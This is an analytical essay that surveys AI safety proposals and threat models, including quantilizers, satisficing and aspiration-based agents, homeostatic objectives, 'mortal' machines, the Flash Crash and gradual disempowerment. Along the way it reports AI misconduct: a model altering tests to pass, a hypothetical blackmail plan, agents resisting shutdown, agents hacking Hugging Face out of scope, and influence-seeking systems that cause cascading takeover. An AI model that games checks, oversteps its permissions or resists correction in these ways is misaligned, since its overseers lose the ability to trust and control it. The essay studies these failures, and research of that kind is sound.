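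Heylighen calls such rules heuristics, and he grants that more computing power greatly improves performance in chess, coding and theorem proving. But he argues that heuristics tend to work only in the field they were made for, and that no amount of thinking removes the uncertainty in markets, societies or the weather. This limits how well a system can pursue one goal in the open world, but it doesn't stop the system from pursuing it. Instrumental convergence doesn't require a system to remove every obstacle. A property developer can't list everything that might delay a new tower, so she deals with each problem as it arises, and if she cares about nothing but the tower, she may bribe an inspector.

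The frame problem is also no easier for regulators, because there is no end to the things that could push a power grid out of its safe range. The grid's controllers handle this by measuring what has gone wrong and correcting it, and a system with a single goal can do that too.

A better version of Heylighen's argument is that a system needs some way to identify which options deserve attention, and that language models get this from human writing, along with human values. But a sense of what is relevant to a task can come without good values, as when a locksmith and a burglar notice the same things about a lock. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is also a claim about what is possible, so facts about how developers currently make language models can't refute it. At most, they show that this method tends to produce knowledge and values together.

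Even that tendency has exceptions. Crime novels and military histories are full of plans for crimes, though Heylighen says that training texts are highly unlikely to contain them. He also describes how a model might try to save a user's job by looking for material to blackmail the user's boss. He expects developers to prevent this with guardrails (trained refusals). If a model needs a guardrail against blackmail, then copying human texts didn't make blackmail implausible enough to prevent it.

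### Training on outcomes

Heylighen discusses training on text and later adjustment with human feedback, which makes a model's answers more pleasing to people. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on outcomes. The model attempts a task such as fixing a program, an automatic test checks the result, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely.

This weakens the link between what a model does and what people write. Suppose the original model cheats in one attempt out of 1,000, by altering the test instead of fixing the program. In 100,000 attempts, it will cheat about 100 times. If the problems are so hard that honest attempts nearly always fail, most passing attempts will be cheats, and training will make cheating more common. Training can therefore make a step normal because it works, even if that step was very implausible in human writing.

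The model may have learned only a narrow habit of altering tests, rather than become a maximiser of test scores. Either way, we can no longer infer that its intermediate steps will be decent just because most of the people who wrote its training texts were. Heylighen's account applies much better to a model that has only learned to predict text than to one that has also had long training on results.

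### Whether language models can respect limits

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, takes almost the opposite view of language models, claiming that models trained with human feedback are optimisers by architecture and so cannot be governed by norms. In Sarma's usage, a rule can be written on a list, such as "do not output this phone number". A norm, such as "do not assert what you have no evidence for", also covers cases that nobody thought of.

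Sarma sets two conditions for a system to respond to norms. It must treat some limits as non-negotiable, whatever it would gain by crossing them. It must also be able to stop when it is about to cross such a limit, even if carrying on has the highest expected value.

According to Sarma, training with human feedback makes it impossible to meet either condition. Developers train a separate program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. It gives each answer a single score that has to combine accuracy, politeness and safety. If accuracy contributes 100 points, the system will sacrifice it for 101 points' worth of user satisfaction. Since the system always produces whatever scores best, it never simply stops. Sarma's example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American court case in which lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT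 whether the cases were real, and it said they were.

Heylighen thinks a language model has no single score, while Sarma thinks it does nothing except maximise one. Sarma is right that there is a score during training, but the reward model normally plays no part when someone uses the finished model. The network gives a probability for each possible next word, and the software picks one of the likely ones. To show that this amounts to maximising reward, one would have to show that the network learned to pursue the score, rather than just learning behaviour that scored well during training.

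Sarma draws this distinction for humans. Natural selection favoured fitness, but it produced creatures that carry out particular adaptations rather than calculate how to maximise their fitness. Sarma denies that the same can be true of trained networks, arguing that maximisation determines every step they take. But that is the point in dispute, and a description of the training process can't settle it.

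The distinction between a limit and a penalty that can be outweighed matters for regulators, even if Sarma is wrong about language models. Suppose a heating system loses 50 points whenever the frail occupant's room falls below 17 °C, and gains one point for every pound it saves on fuel. On a night when it can save £60 by letting the room go cold, it will do so. It might look like a regulator for months, until fuel is expensive enough for the savings to outweigh the penalty.

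### Motives that apply to actions

Carlsmith (2025) accepts more of the classic argument than Heylighen does, but he doesn't think safety requires perfect values. His paper *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* reviews the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He wrote it when he was about to start a job at the AI company Anthropic, but he was speaking only for himself.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect current training methods to produce a tangle of strange drives, and they expect those drives to lead to catastrophe once AI systems are powerful enough. Carlsmith finds the strange drives quite plausible. He also accepts Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, at least for systems that optimise hard for long-term goals. But he argues that developers don't need to build systems with "long-term consequentialist motivations we're happy to see optimized extremely hard".

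Only what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI would need perfect motives, because it would run the future without accepting correction. Carlsmith points out that even a sovereign AI with perfect values would take over the world. He would prefer developers to aim for something closer to a "corrigible" AI, which has imperfect motives but follows instructions safely and doesn't resist when people switch it off or change it.

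The most important motives here concern actions rather than their long-term results. An honest person considers whether each thing she might say would be a lie. She won't tell one lie now to avoid telling five later, so she isn't minimising the number of lies. She rules out the dishonest options and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than always looking for the most honest action. Carlsmith suggests that a safe AI could rule out seizing power in the same way. Such a filter resembles a regulator's acceptable range because it treats all the options that pass alike.

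Carlsmith suspects that a concept can tolerate more error when used as a filter than as a target. A program with a rough idea of what a cat is can recognise cats in unfamiliar photographs. But if it has to produce the most cat-like image possible, its search will tend to find images where that idea is wrong. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. This AI is still safe if schmonesty also rules out the lies that would bring it power, but the concept's strangeness makes that harder to predict.

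Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system with many drives will probably have at least one that nothing can satisfy, and that this drive will give it a reason to take over. Carlsmith replies that the system need not act on that reason. It may also dislike the means it would have to use, or fear the consequences of failure, and these motives can outweigh the insatiable drive unless taking over has almost no drawbacks.

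Carlsmith admits that this leaves serious problems. Companies will want AI systems that can pursue results over several years, so at least some systems will have a reason to seek power. A system that refuses to lie may find a route to power that involves no lies, and the more routes there are, the less each prohibition helps. Absolute prohibitions would probably make a system too cautious to be useful, so he would give its limits great but finite weight. By Sarma's standard, these would be strong preferences, not limits. Carlsmith warns that if their weight is too low, the incentive to seek power will outweigh them.

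He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that such a system could be safe. But he still calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human systems to refuse power when they have strange drives. If developers have to rely on this with early systems, he wants them to move quickly to some other arrangement.

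## The case for building regulators on purpose

The restraint Carlsmith hopes for depends on what a system happens to learn in training. Other researchers want to build restraint into the system's design, because they think mistakes in an objective will do less harm if the system never tries to maximise it.

### Satisficers

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for how people choose when they can't compare every option. Someone who needs a flat may view one after another and take the first that is good enough. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) turns this into a rule for a machine. The agent tries actions until it finds one whose value exceeds an aspiration level, R, then keeps choosing that action, so it doesn't have to examine the rest.

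In a passage that *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) quotes, Simon suggests that people's aspiration level rises when they easily find satisfactory options and falls when they don't. This may suit someone looking for a flat, but a very capable machine would find nearly everything easy. If its aspiration level rose with every success, it might end up behaving much like a maximiser, so a designer who wants restraint would have to limit the rise.

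Even with a fixed threshold, satisficing limits how long a system searches but not which acceptable option it takes, so the paperclip factory's satisficing manager could still strip the town's telephone lines instead of using the wire in the storeroom. The rule in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* can favour the worse plan. Once some action clears the threshold, the agent chooses the action with the highest average reward so far, so an agent that had tried both plans would strip the telephone lines.

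### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed choosing at random among the good options. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her design. The designer starts with a distribution over actions, γ, that there is some reason to trust, such as one that gives each action the probability that a human would take it. The agent, which Taylor calls a quantilizer, ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. With the human distribution and q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of what a human might do.

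In one of Taylor's examples, a system has to make money on the stock market, and its utility function ignores the risk of a crash. Suppose γ consists of the trades that human traders make, and one in a million of these would set off a crash. A maximiser looks for the most profitable trade of all and makes it even if it causes a crash.

To see what a quantilizer does, let p(a) be the probability of action a in γ. Let c(a) be the harm from that action that the utility function misses, which is never less than zero. The quantilizer gives each action in the top fraction the probability p(a)/q, since dividing by q makes these probabilities add up to one. It gives every other action a probability of zero. Its expected harm therefore has a limit:

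Σ (top q) [p(a)/q] × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ (all a) p(a) × c(a)

The right side is at least as large as the left because it also counts the harm from actions that the quantilizer never takes. The sum on the right is the expected harm of γ, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of γ, even if nobody knows which actions are dangerous. With q = 0.1, the chance of a crash is at most one in 100,000, and it gets that high only if all the trades that cause crashes are in the top tenth. With q = 0.01, the limit is one in 10,000.

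Taylor also proved that if the designer knows only the average harm of γ, no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) explains that a rule becomes risky when it makes any single action much more likely than it is in γ, since all the harm might come from that action. Giving the agent a bonus for ordinary actions doesn't solve this if the agent still chooses the single action with the highest total.

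A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests drawing N actions from γ and taking the best, a simpler method that is almost as good. Drawing ten gives the same limit on harm as q = 0.1. The agent can take a one-in-a-million trade only if it is among the ten, and the chance of that is at most ten in a million.

Random choice also helps when an agent's measurements are wrong. Suppose a robot finds 100 places where its sensor reports a reward of at least 0.9 out of 1, but in five of them the sensor is faulty and the true reward is zero. A maximiser may well go to one of those five, since a fault can produce the highest reading. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) shows that an agent that chooses among the 100 places at random can expect a true reward of at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The paper's guarantee for more complicated settings can be much weaker, but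 is still better than the one for ordinary reward-seeking agents.

### What quantilizers can't guarantee

These guarantees are only as good as γ. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. It also warns that developers can seemingly improve performance by accepting more risk, until the system fails, possibly without any sign beforehand. They will be tempted to do so because a quantilizer seldom takes actions that are rare in γ, whether brilliant or disastrous. If only one human trader in a billion would think of a certain clever strategy, an agent with q = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 100 million chance of choosing it.

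MIRI reports that quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. Suppose an agent makes six decisions in a row, each with ten options that are equally likely in γ, and a disaster happens only if it takes one particular option every time. Someone who followed γ would cause the disaster once in a million tries. But if that option scores highest at each decision, an agent with q = 0.1 takes it every time and causes the disaster. The agent is only ten times as likely as someone following γ to take the option at each decision, but over six decisions this makes the disaster a million times as likely. The designer could restore the original guarantee by having the agent choose among complete six-step plans, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the length of the task.

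Carey points out that the proof also assumes the utility function misses only harm. If people's ordinary actions also do much unmeasured good, selecting the top tenth might remove the good and keep the harm. If there is no limit to the unmeasured good and harm, only plain imitation of γ has any guarantee. Carey thinks quantilizers might suit tasks where a modest improvement on human performance is enough and the designers have captured everything important in the utility function or in γ. He thinks experiments should determine whether any important tasks are like this. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

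### Passing a target from step to step

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research leads SatisfIA, a project to design agents without a utility function. The user gives the agent an aspiration, a constraint on the results it should achieve. In the simplest case, the aspiration sets the expected value of some total, such as the number of apples the agent brings home. Unlike a satisficer that needs at least three apples, an agent with an aspiration of three would not accept three hundred.

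The agent first works out the most and the least it could achieve from each situation. In one of the project's examples, it can walk to a market, which always works, or take public transport, which has a one-in-three chance of arriving too late. At the market it can buy three apples or six. It can therefore bring home between 3 and 6 apples on average if it walks, but only between 2 and 4 if it takes public transport, because it gets none when it arrives too late.

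Suppose the aspiration is 3 and the agent takes public transport. Three is halfway between 2 and 4. If the agent reaches the market, it keeps the same relative position in the new range, so its aspiration becomes 4.5, halfway between 3 and 6. It meets this by tossing a coin to decide between three apples and six. The average over many trips is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3, as the user asked. In general, the agent finds the new target from

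(new target − new minimum) / (new maximum − new minimum) = (old target − old minimum) / (old maximum − old minimum)

Sometimes no single action's range contains the target. If the aspiration is one apple, the agent could toss a coin to choose between staying at home and taking public transport with an aspiration of two apples.

The project has proved that this method achieves the target in expectation, so long as the target was attainable at the start and the agent's model of the world is correct. But it guarantees only the average. In the example, the agent brings home zero, three or six apples with equal probability, although it could have walked and bought three every time. In a more important task, such variation could be catastrophic. SatisfIA describes an agent that has to return the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level, and could do so in expectation by choosing at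 random, with the right probabilities, between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The project's agents therefore choose intermediate actions where they can.

Since few plans hit an exact average, the project also lets users set a target range. The agent passes the whole range from step to step. It shifts the range to fit what the next step can deliver, and shrinks it if necessary. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend this to several quantities at once. For example, a user might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of oranges and apples, for at most one euro each. With o oranges, a apples and a cost of c euros, the acceptable set is

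{(o, a, c): o, a ≥ 0; c ≤ o + a = 10}

The agent never combines the fruit and the money into a single score. If the set is attainable, the agent can guarantee that the expected totals fall inside it. The proof assumes a known world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can never return to a state it has left.

### Choosing among acceptable plans

Whereas a maximiser usually has only one best plan or very few, an aspiration usually leaves many plans open, so the designer can add criteria that favour cautious ones. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that resemble what people normally do and avoiding situations from which the agent could throw its surroundings into disorder, whether deliberately or because of a fault. They measure this potential for disorder by the entropy, or unpredictability, of the most chaotic future the agent could cause.

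Good criteria are hard to find. SatisfIA tried two simple ones on an agent that has a week to collect exactly fourteen apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. The first was to stay near the middle of what was still achievable, which led the agent to harvest the maximum of six on each of the first two days. The second was to avoid large harvests, so the agent did nothing for four days and then had to harvest six on each of the last two. Both criteria were meant to prevent extreme actions, but they failed because they were based only on the next step.

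Dima and colleagues warn against choosing the plan that scores best on any measure of safety, because an incomplete measure would be another misspecified objective. They prefer to choose at random among acceptable actions, with safer actions more likely to be chosen. Their reason is the same as Taylor's: a random acceptable action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

The project's method would be hard to apply to current language models. It assumes that engineers write the decision procedure themselves and keep it separate from the agent's model of the world, but a language model is a single trained network. The evidence so far consists of proofs and small simulations. The project also does not yet address agents that get other agents to maximise for them.

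### Agents with several set points

Roland Pihlakas, an AI safety researcher, proposes changing the objective rather than the method of choosing. He wants agents to have several needs, each with a set point, and to lose score for having too much as well as too little. A simple formula is

score = −Σ wᵢ × (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

where wᵢ is the weight of each need. Because the formula squares the deviations, one large deviation costs more than several small ones.

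Suppose a household robot has ten hours a week to divide between cooking and cleaning, and the set point for each is five hours. With both weights equal to 1, five hours of each gives a score of 0, while ten hours of cooking and no cleaning gives −(5 − 10)² − (5 − 0)² = −50. A maximiser with the objective 2x + y, where x is the hours of cooking and y the hours of cleaning, would score 15 for dividing the time equally and 20 for spending all ten hours cooking, so it would never clean.

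Squaring also makes the agent attend to whichever need is furthest from its set point. If the robot has done four hours of cooking and no cleaning, another hour of cooking improves its score by 1, while an hour of cleaning improves it by 9.

Errors in the weights also matter less. If the maximiser values an hour of cooking even 1% more than an hour of cleaning, it will cook for all ten hours. If the homeostatic agent's designers give cooking double weight by mistake, it will still divide the time equally, because it can meet both set points. If it has only eight hours, the mistake leads it to cook for about 4.3 hours and clean for 3.7. I think this is the best argument for the design, since developers are bound to get some weights wrong.

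Some objectives, such as saving money, have no obvious set point. For these, Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns, so each extra unit adds less to the score than the last. For example, replacing 2x + y with 2 log x + log y changes the best division of the ten hours from 10 and 0 to about 6.7 and 3.3.

An agent that always picks the plan with the highest score is still a maximiser, even if its score has this shape. The design protects only the needs on its list, so a farming system could still poison a river if no set point covers it. Wrong set points are another danger, and choosing them well is part of any risk assessment.

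### What set points are supposed to achieve

Pihlakas expects homeostatic agents to stop when they have done enough. The formula partly supports this. If the robot has twenty hours available, it will use only ten, because more cooking or cleaning would lower its score. The maximiser would use all twenty. But the robot will start again when the house gets dirty. Designers also need to distinguish between reaching a target and maintaining it. As Pihlakas points out, someone who orders 100 paperclips probably intends to take them away, so the agent shouldn't guard the pile to keep the number at 100.

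Pihlakas also expects lower stakes. The highest possible score is 0, so a robot with a score of −1 can gain at most one point from any plan. A maximiser of 2x + y has no such ceiling. But the homeostatic score has no floor, so a variable far from its set point can produce an enormous penalty, and the cap on gains doesn't limit what the agent might do to prevent that loss. He acknowledges that someone could manipulate an agent by pushing one of its variables out of range.

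The third benefit he claims is that people will find it easier to interrupt such agents or change their goals, because less depends on any one objective. This claim has weaker support, since an agent's response to interruption depends largely on how the designers score the time after a shutdown. If that time counts as zero, being off can't lower the score of an agent with this formula, because its score is never above zero while it is on. It might even switch itself off to avoid further penalties. But if the designers keep scoring the state of the house, the agent has a reason to stay on whenever it expects the house to get worse without it.

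Pihlakas says he has used objectives of this kind in workforce planning software for about 15 years. That is useful evidence that the method can balance competing needs in practice. It is little evidence of how such systems would respond to interruption, because software can plan staff hours without taking into account whether anyone will turn it off.

### Machines that regulate their own condition

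The heater and the household robot regulate something outside themselves. A machine can also regulate its own condition, as animals do. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes machines that monitor internal variables such as energy, heat and wear, and try to keep each within a viable range. The agent's reward at each moment is

r = r_task − λ × c_H

where r_task is the reward for its work, c_H is the cost of being outside its viable ranges, and λ sets how much its own condition matters.

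Candia-Rivera hopes that this will make machines more robust and adaptable, and that success at a task won't compensate for severe internal damage. But subtracting a penalty doesn't by itself ensure this. Suppose a rescue robot gets 60 points for reaching someone in a burning building, and the heat would give it an internal cost of 10. With λ = 5, the penalty is 50 and the robot goes in. With λ = 7, the penalty is 70 and it stays outside. Making the robot protect itself more reliably also makes it more likely to abandon the person.

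Some researchers think machines need something like this to care about others. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, argue that care comes from living with vulnerability and the possibility of death. They call an agent mortal if it can enter states it can never recover from and will drift into them unless it acts. To survive for long, such an agent has to understand its surroundings and keep its options open. Other agents affect those options, so it has reason to help the ones it depends on, and it may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself. The researchers suggest that a machine without this experience of vulnerability would have motives alien to ours.

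They describe keeping options open as maximising empowerment, which is an agent's capacity to influence what happens next. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, gives the standard measure:

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here H(S) is the uncertainty about future states, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the agent's actions. Empowerment is high when many futures are possible and the agent can reliably choose between them. It is zero for someone who can't affect anything, and can be log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, for someone who can enter any of ten rooms.

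Maximising empowerment brings back much of the classic alignment problem, because an agent that does so seeks control by design, whereas one that only keeps a few internal variables within limits may need little control over the world. Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that cooperation usually leaves everyone with more options than conflict does, because agents can share resources and information. That may be true among agents that need one another, but it is less reassuring about a machine that could replace its human partners with other machines.

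They also expect mortal agents to avoid irreversible gambles, which would be valuable in a powerful system. But an action can be irreversible for a person and still leave all the agent's own options open, as demolishing somebody's home might.

### Whether vulnerability leads to care

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite experiments with simulated agents. In one, an agent that shared its world with a pet aimed to keep as many future paths open as possible. It gave up some of its own freedom of movement so that the pet could move more, although nobody had given it the aim of helping. But the researchers had included the pet's states among those the agent took into account.

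Another experiment paired agents that each had to maintain their own internal balance to survive. Agents that could see their partner's condition didn't help unless their own drive also included the partner's deviation from its set points. So vulnerability wasn't enough to produce care, even when an agent could see that its partner was in trouble. Developers who added people's needs to an agent's objective would still have to decide which needs to include and how to measure them, as in the classic alignment problem.

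Kiefer, who co-wrote the embodiment paper, thinks that ordinary digital machines can't truly care about anything. He argues that in living things, physical processes and thinking are inseparable, and natural fluctuations help produce action. Digital computers suppress these fluctuations so that the same program can run on any suitable hardware. Kiefer thinks this lack of real motivation helps explain failures such as a cleaning robot turning off its camera so that it sees no mess. He prefers "mortal" computers, whose software would die with their hardware, and which would also be harder to copy and scale up. But a machine can be dangerous without truly wanting anything, so his theory matters more to whether machines can share our values than to whether they can harm us.

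### The self-preservation objection

The main objection to these machines is that self-preservation is one of their built-in goals. Instrumental convergence already gives many systems a reason to keep running, but that reason depends on their other goals. If a better system could look after the museum's paintings, a machine whose only goal was to look after them would have no reason to resist being replaced, but one that also had to preserve itself would.

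Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their agents might resist shutdown or correction. They answer that a powerful machine with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable machines may accept correction because they share some of our priorities. But shared priorities don't prevent conflicts over survival. Two thirsty people may understand each other's need and still fight over the last bottle of water. Kiefer argues that agency is not essentially a drive for self-preservation at any cost, at least if "self" is defined narrowly. An agent might still be driven to preserve a self in some broader sense, so developers would need to know what their machine treated as part of itself.

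Heylighen draws the opposite conclusion from the comparison with living things. He thinks current AI systems are safer because they have not evolved to preserve themselves. On this view, giving machines a drive to survive would add a new danger.

Developers could give a machine some self-regulation without a drive to keep itself running. A delivery robot can return to its charger when its battery falls to 20%, and its designers can exclude the time after a shutdown from its score. The robot would keep its battery charged while working but have no built-in reason to resist being turned off. This would satisfy people who want reliable machines, but not those who think a machine can't really care unless it has something to lose.

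## The case that catastrophe needs no maximiser

Some researchers think the greatest harm could come from many AI systems reacting to one another, even if none of them has a harmful goal. A delivery robot that keeps its battery charged and lets people switch it off may be safe on its own, but a city could have ten thousand of them, along with automated warehouses, traffic lights and pricing programs, all reacting to one another. These researchers think it is a mistake to ask whether an AI system is a maximiser, because that question concerns only one system at a time.

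### The Flash Crash

A well-documented example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell steeply and largely recovered the same afternoon. Staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that fears of an economic meltdown in Europe had taken the Dow down 2.5% before the crash began.

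At 2:32 p.m., a fund manager's program started selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the S&P 500 share index, to protect the fund against a fall in the shares it owned. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program followed a simple rule, regardless of price or time:

contracts to sell this minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the previous minute

The program resembled a regulator, since it held its sales at a set point of 9% of trading volume. Tying sales to volume normally stops a big seller from swamping the market. But that afternoon, high-frequency traders' programs passed the same contracts rapidly back and forth, which made volume a bad guide to demand. The investigators, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), called this a "hot-potato" effect.

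The selling program sells 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, so if 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, it sells 900 in the next. If the high-frequency programs then trade among themselves until volume reaches 40,000 a minute, the selling program sells 3,600, even though no new buyer has appeared. By 2:45, it had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion. That is about 2,700 a minute, so if the program kept to its rule, roughly 30,000 contracts were changing hands every minute.

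According to the official report, as quoted in *The Flash Crash*, a study of high-frequency trading, other traders spread the fall to the share market by buying E-Minis while selling the shares in the index or a fund that tracks it. The E-Mini's price fell by more than 5% between 2:41 and 2:45:27. Some high-frequency firms' programs pulled out of the market, which made prices fall faster. By 2:45:28, the remaining orders to buy E-Minis covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

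Another automatic rule halted the fall about thirteen and a half minutes after the selling began, when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The selling program kept running until 2:51 p.m., as the price rose.

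A price limit would surely have helped, and its absence was arguably the fund manager's fault. But the rule became dangerous only because other programs raised the volume, so someone who tested it alone might have found nothing wrong. The rule also accounted for less than half of investors' net sales of 80,000 contracts in those thirteen minutes.

The crash may not have come only from programs with harmless goals. Encyclopedia.pub reports that in 2015 US prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with fraud and market manipulation, and that he had placed thousands of E-Mini orders just before the crash. But the loop between the selling program and the high-frequency programs could have worked the same way without him.

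### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Two regulators are enough to produce a milder version of the problem. Suppose an office has a heater that supplies 0.9 kilowatts for each degree below 21 °C and a cooler that removes 0.9 kilowatts for each degree above 19 °C. On a day when it is 20 °C outside, the room would stay at 20 °C with both machines off. But with each machine working as its designer intended, the heater supplies 0.9 kilowatts all day and the cooler removes the same amount.

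Lewis Hammond and colleagues (2025) describe three ways in which AI agents can fail together: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Two ambulance dispatchers with the same aim miscoordinate if each sends its only ambulance to the same accident, leaving another accident uncovered. A heater and a cooler are in conflict if their set points are incompatible. Two shops' pricing programs collude if they learn to keep prices high together, at their customers' expense.

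Großmann (2026) sums up the general point in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*: alignment "does not compose". Evidence that each system is aligned doesn't carry over to the group, and evidence about the group doesn't carry over to a society containing it.

In one experiment Großmann cites, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared single AI systems with organisations made up of several systems, all built from models trained to follow the same written ethical principles. The organisations met their business goals more effectively but did worse on the ethical criteria. In another, De Marzo and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a default opinion and found that pressure to conform could push a whole population to the opposite opinion.

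Großmann concedes that these studies use different notions of alignment and that none of them shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. In a real incident in 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but this doesn't show that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand either. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because its task was otherwise impossible and its "peers [were] doing it". The group seems to have made that agent's behaviour worse, but an agent that gives in to such pressure was not perfectly safe before.

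### Targets that replace their purpose

The Flash Crash took minutes, but Paul Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* (2019) that a catastrophe could also develop over years, without any moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. He explains that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test thousands of messages to see which ones win votes for its candidate, but it can't find out in the same way which messages help voters work out whether that candidate would create the kind of society they want.

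Machine learning makes this kind of trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects measurable goals to win out over the purposes they stood for. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them. People would notice some of these failures and improve the measures. Eventually, improving the measures would become too complicated for people, who would leave it to more trial and error with another measurable goal.

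Replacing maximisers with satisficers would not stop AI systems from meeting a target in ways that defeat its purpose. Suppose a town has 200 burglaries a month and residents report 60% of them, or 120. The police use an AI system to get reported burglaries below 100. Extra patrols would prevent 40 burglaries and cut reports to 96. A longer reporting form would be cheaper and prevent none, but if it lowered the share that residents report to 45%, reports would fall to 90. A satisficer could choose either plan, since both meet the target.

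Such systems could cause a catastrophe without doing anything openly violent. In a comment under the essay, Christiano says developers could probably train systems to avoid killing people by having them choose actions that would look acceptable on video. But the videos might still look acceptable after people had lost the ability to steer society.

In the second half of the essay, Christiano describes a faster failure. Training may sometimes produce systems that seek influence, and these will tend to spread because performing well is a good way to gain influence. They may behave well until a war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes recovery impossible. A few automated systems then fail, which creates conditions that were absent from other systems' training, and those systems fail too. The failures would spread as they did in the Flash Crash, but with no pause to stop them. But systems that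 seek influence do have a dangerous goal, so this half is closer to the classic argument.

A cascade could begin without any such goal if many systems shared a weakness. The Gradient Institute notes that a single unusual case can make similar agents fail at once. Since they all reach the same wrong answer with high confidence, a human supervisor may think the agents have checked one another's work.

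### Processes that outlast their members

Suppose a farm's manager pollutes a river, and the owners hire a replacement who refuses to. The farm's costs rise, so the supermarket buys its grain from a cheaper farm that also pollutes the river, and the river gets no cleaner. Knowing how the grain market works helps explain the pollution more than knowing who manages each farm.

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, describes robust agent-agnostic processes. A process is agent-agnostic if it is "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts", in the definition that an Oregon State University discussion group circulated. Critch's most obvious examples are wars and economies. He tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person or machine is the cause. One of his collaborators, who writes as tkgilbert, says that in such cases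 one should ask whether a market has monopolies or unions, and how regulation works, before asking what a particular firm will do.

Suppose that automated companies run the farms, mines and factories, and mostly supply one another. Catastrophe could follow even if each company does what its shareholders want, because the people who live downriver of the factories may not be shareholders. A system with a perfectly specified objective can serve its owners and still harm people whose interests that objective leaves out. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats this as one of three sources of misalignment, alongside badly specified objectives and people's inability to see what a system is doing.

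This answers the objection only in part. Shareholders drink water too, and they could vote to stop a process that was going to kill them. Critch's stories need another reason why they wouldn't. Perhaps no company can afford to stop alone, or people no longer understand what the companies are doing.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Catastrophe might also happen because people had lost their influence, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call gradual disempowerment. They argue that institutions serve people partly because the institutions need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep its people healthy and educated, even if its leaders care little about them. If AI systems did the work and automated companies paid the taxes, that reason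 would weaken. Nobody would have to intend this, since each employer or ministry would only be replacing people with something cheaper or better.

Public consultations show how people could stop taking part in an institution that still formally exists. Many institutions rely on the fact that large-scale action takes time and money, and Großmann warns that AI could overwhelm them by making it possible to write comments and applications with very little of either. If a planning office that used to get 300 comments gets 300,000, it will need AI to read them, and soon hardly any people may be writing or reading the comments. Christiano describes the extreme case, in which military leaders issue an order and find that the automated system they nominally command ignores it.

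People might keep their power through votes, property and legal rights even if nobody needed their work. Pensioners do no paid work and are politically powerful in many countries. But those countries still depend on the work of younger people, many of whom expect to draw a pension themselves. The case for gradual disempowerment therefore depends on whether formal rights would survive for long once most people were no longer economically important, and there is no close historical precedent for that.

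### Whether solving alignment would be enough

Großmann's paper also claims that alignment is not well defined and that nobody can solve it. People's values differ and change, and AI systems may themselves change them. If we instead call a system misaligned whenever it turns out to have caused harm, the term stops being useful. For example, suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system's makers would have been delighted, but if transformers later caused great harm, we would have to say the system had been misaligned all along.

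The claim that alignment can't be solved rests partly on proofs that no general procedure can certify every sufficiently powerful system. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results, so they don't rule out checking a particular system for a particular property. He also argues that very rare failures add up. If a model fails once in ten million requests and handles a billion a day, it fails 100 times a day. Whether that matters depends on how bad one failure can be and whether it spreads.

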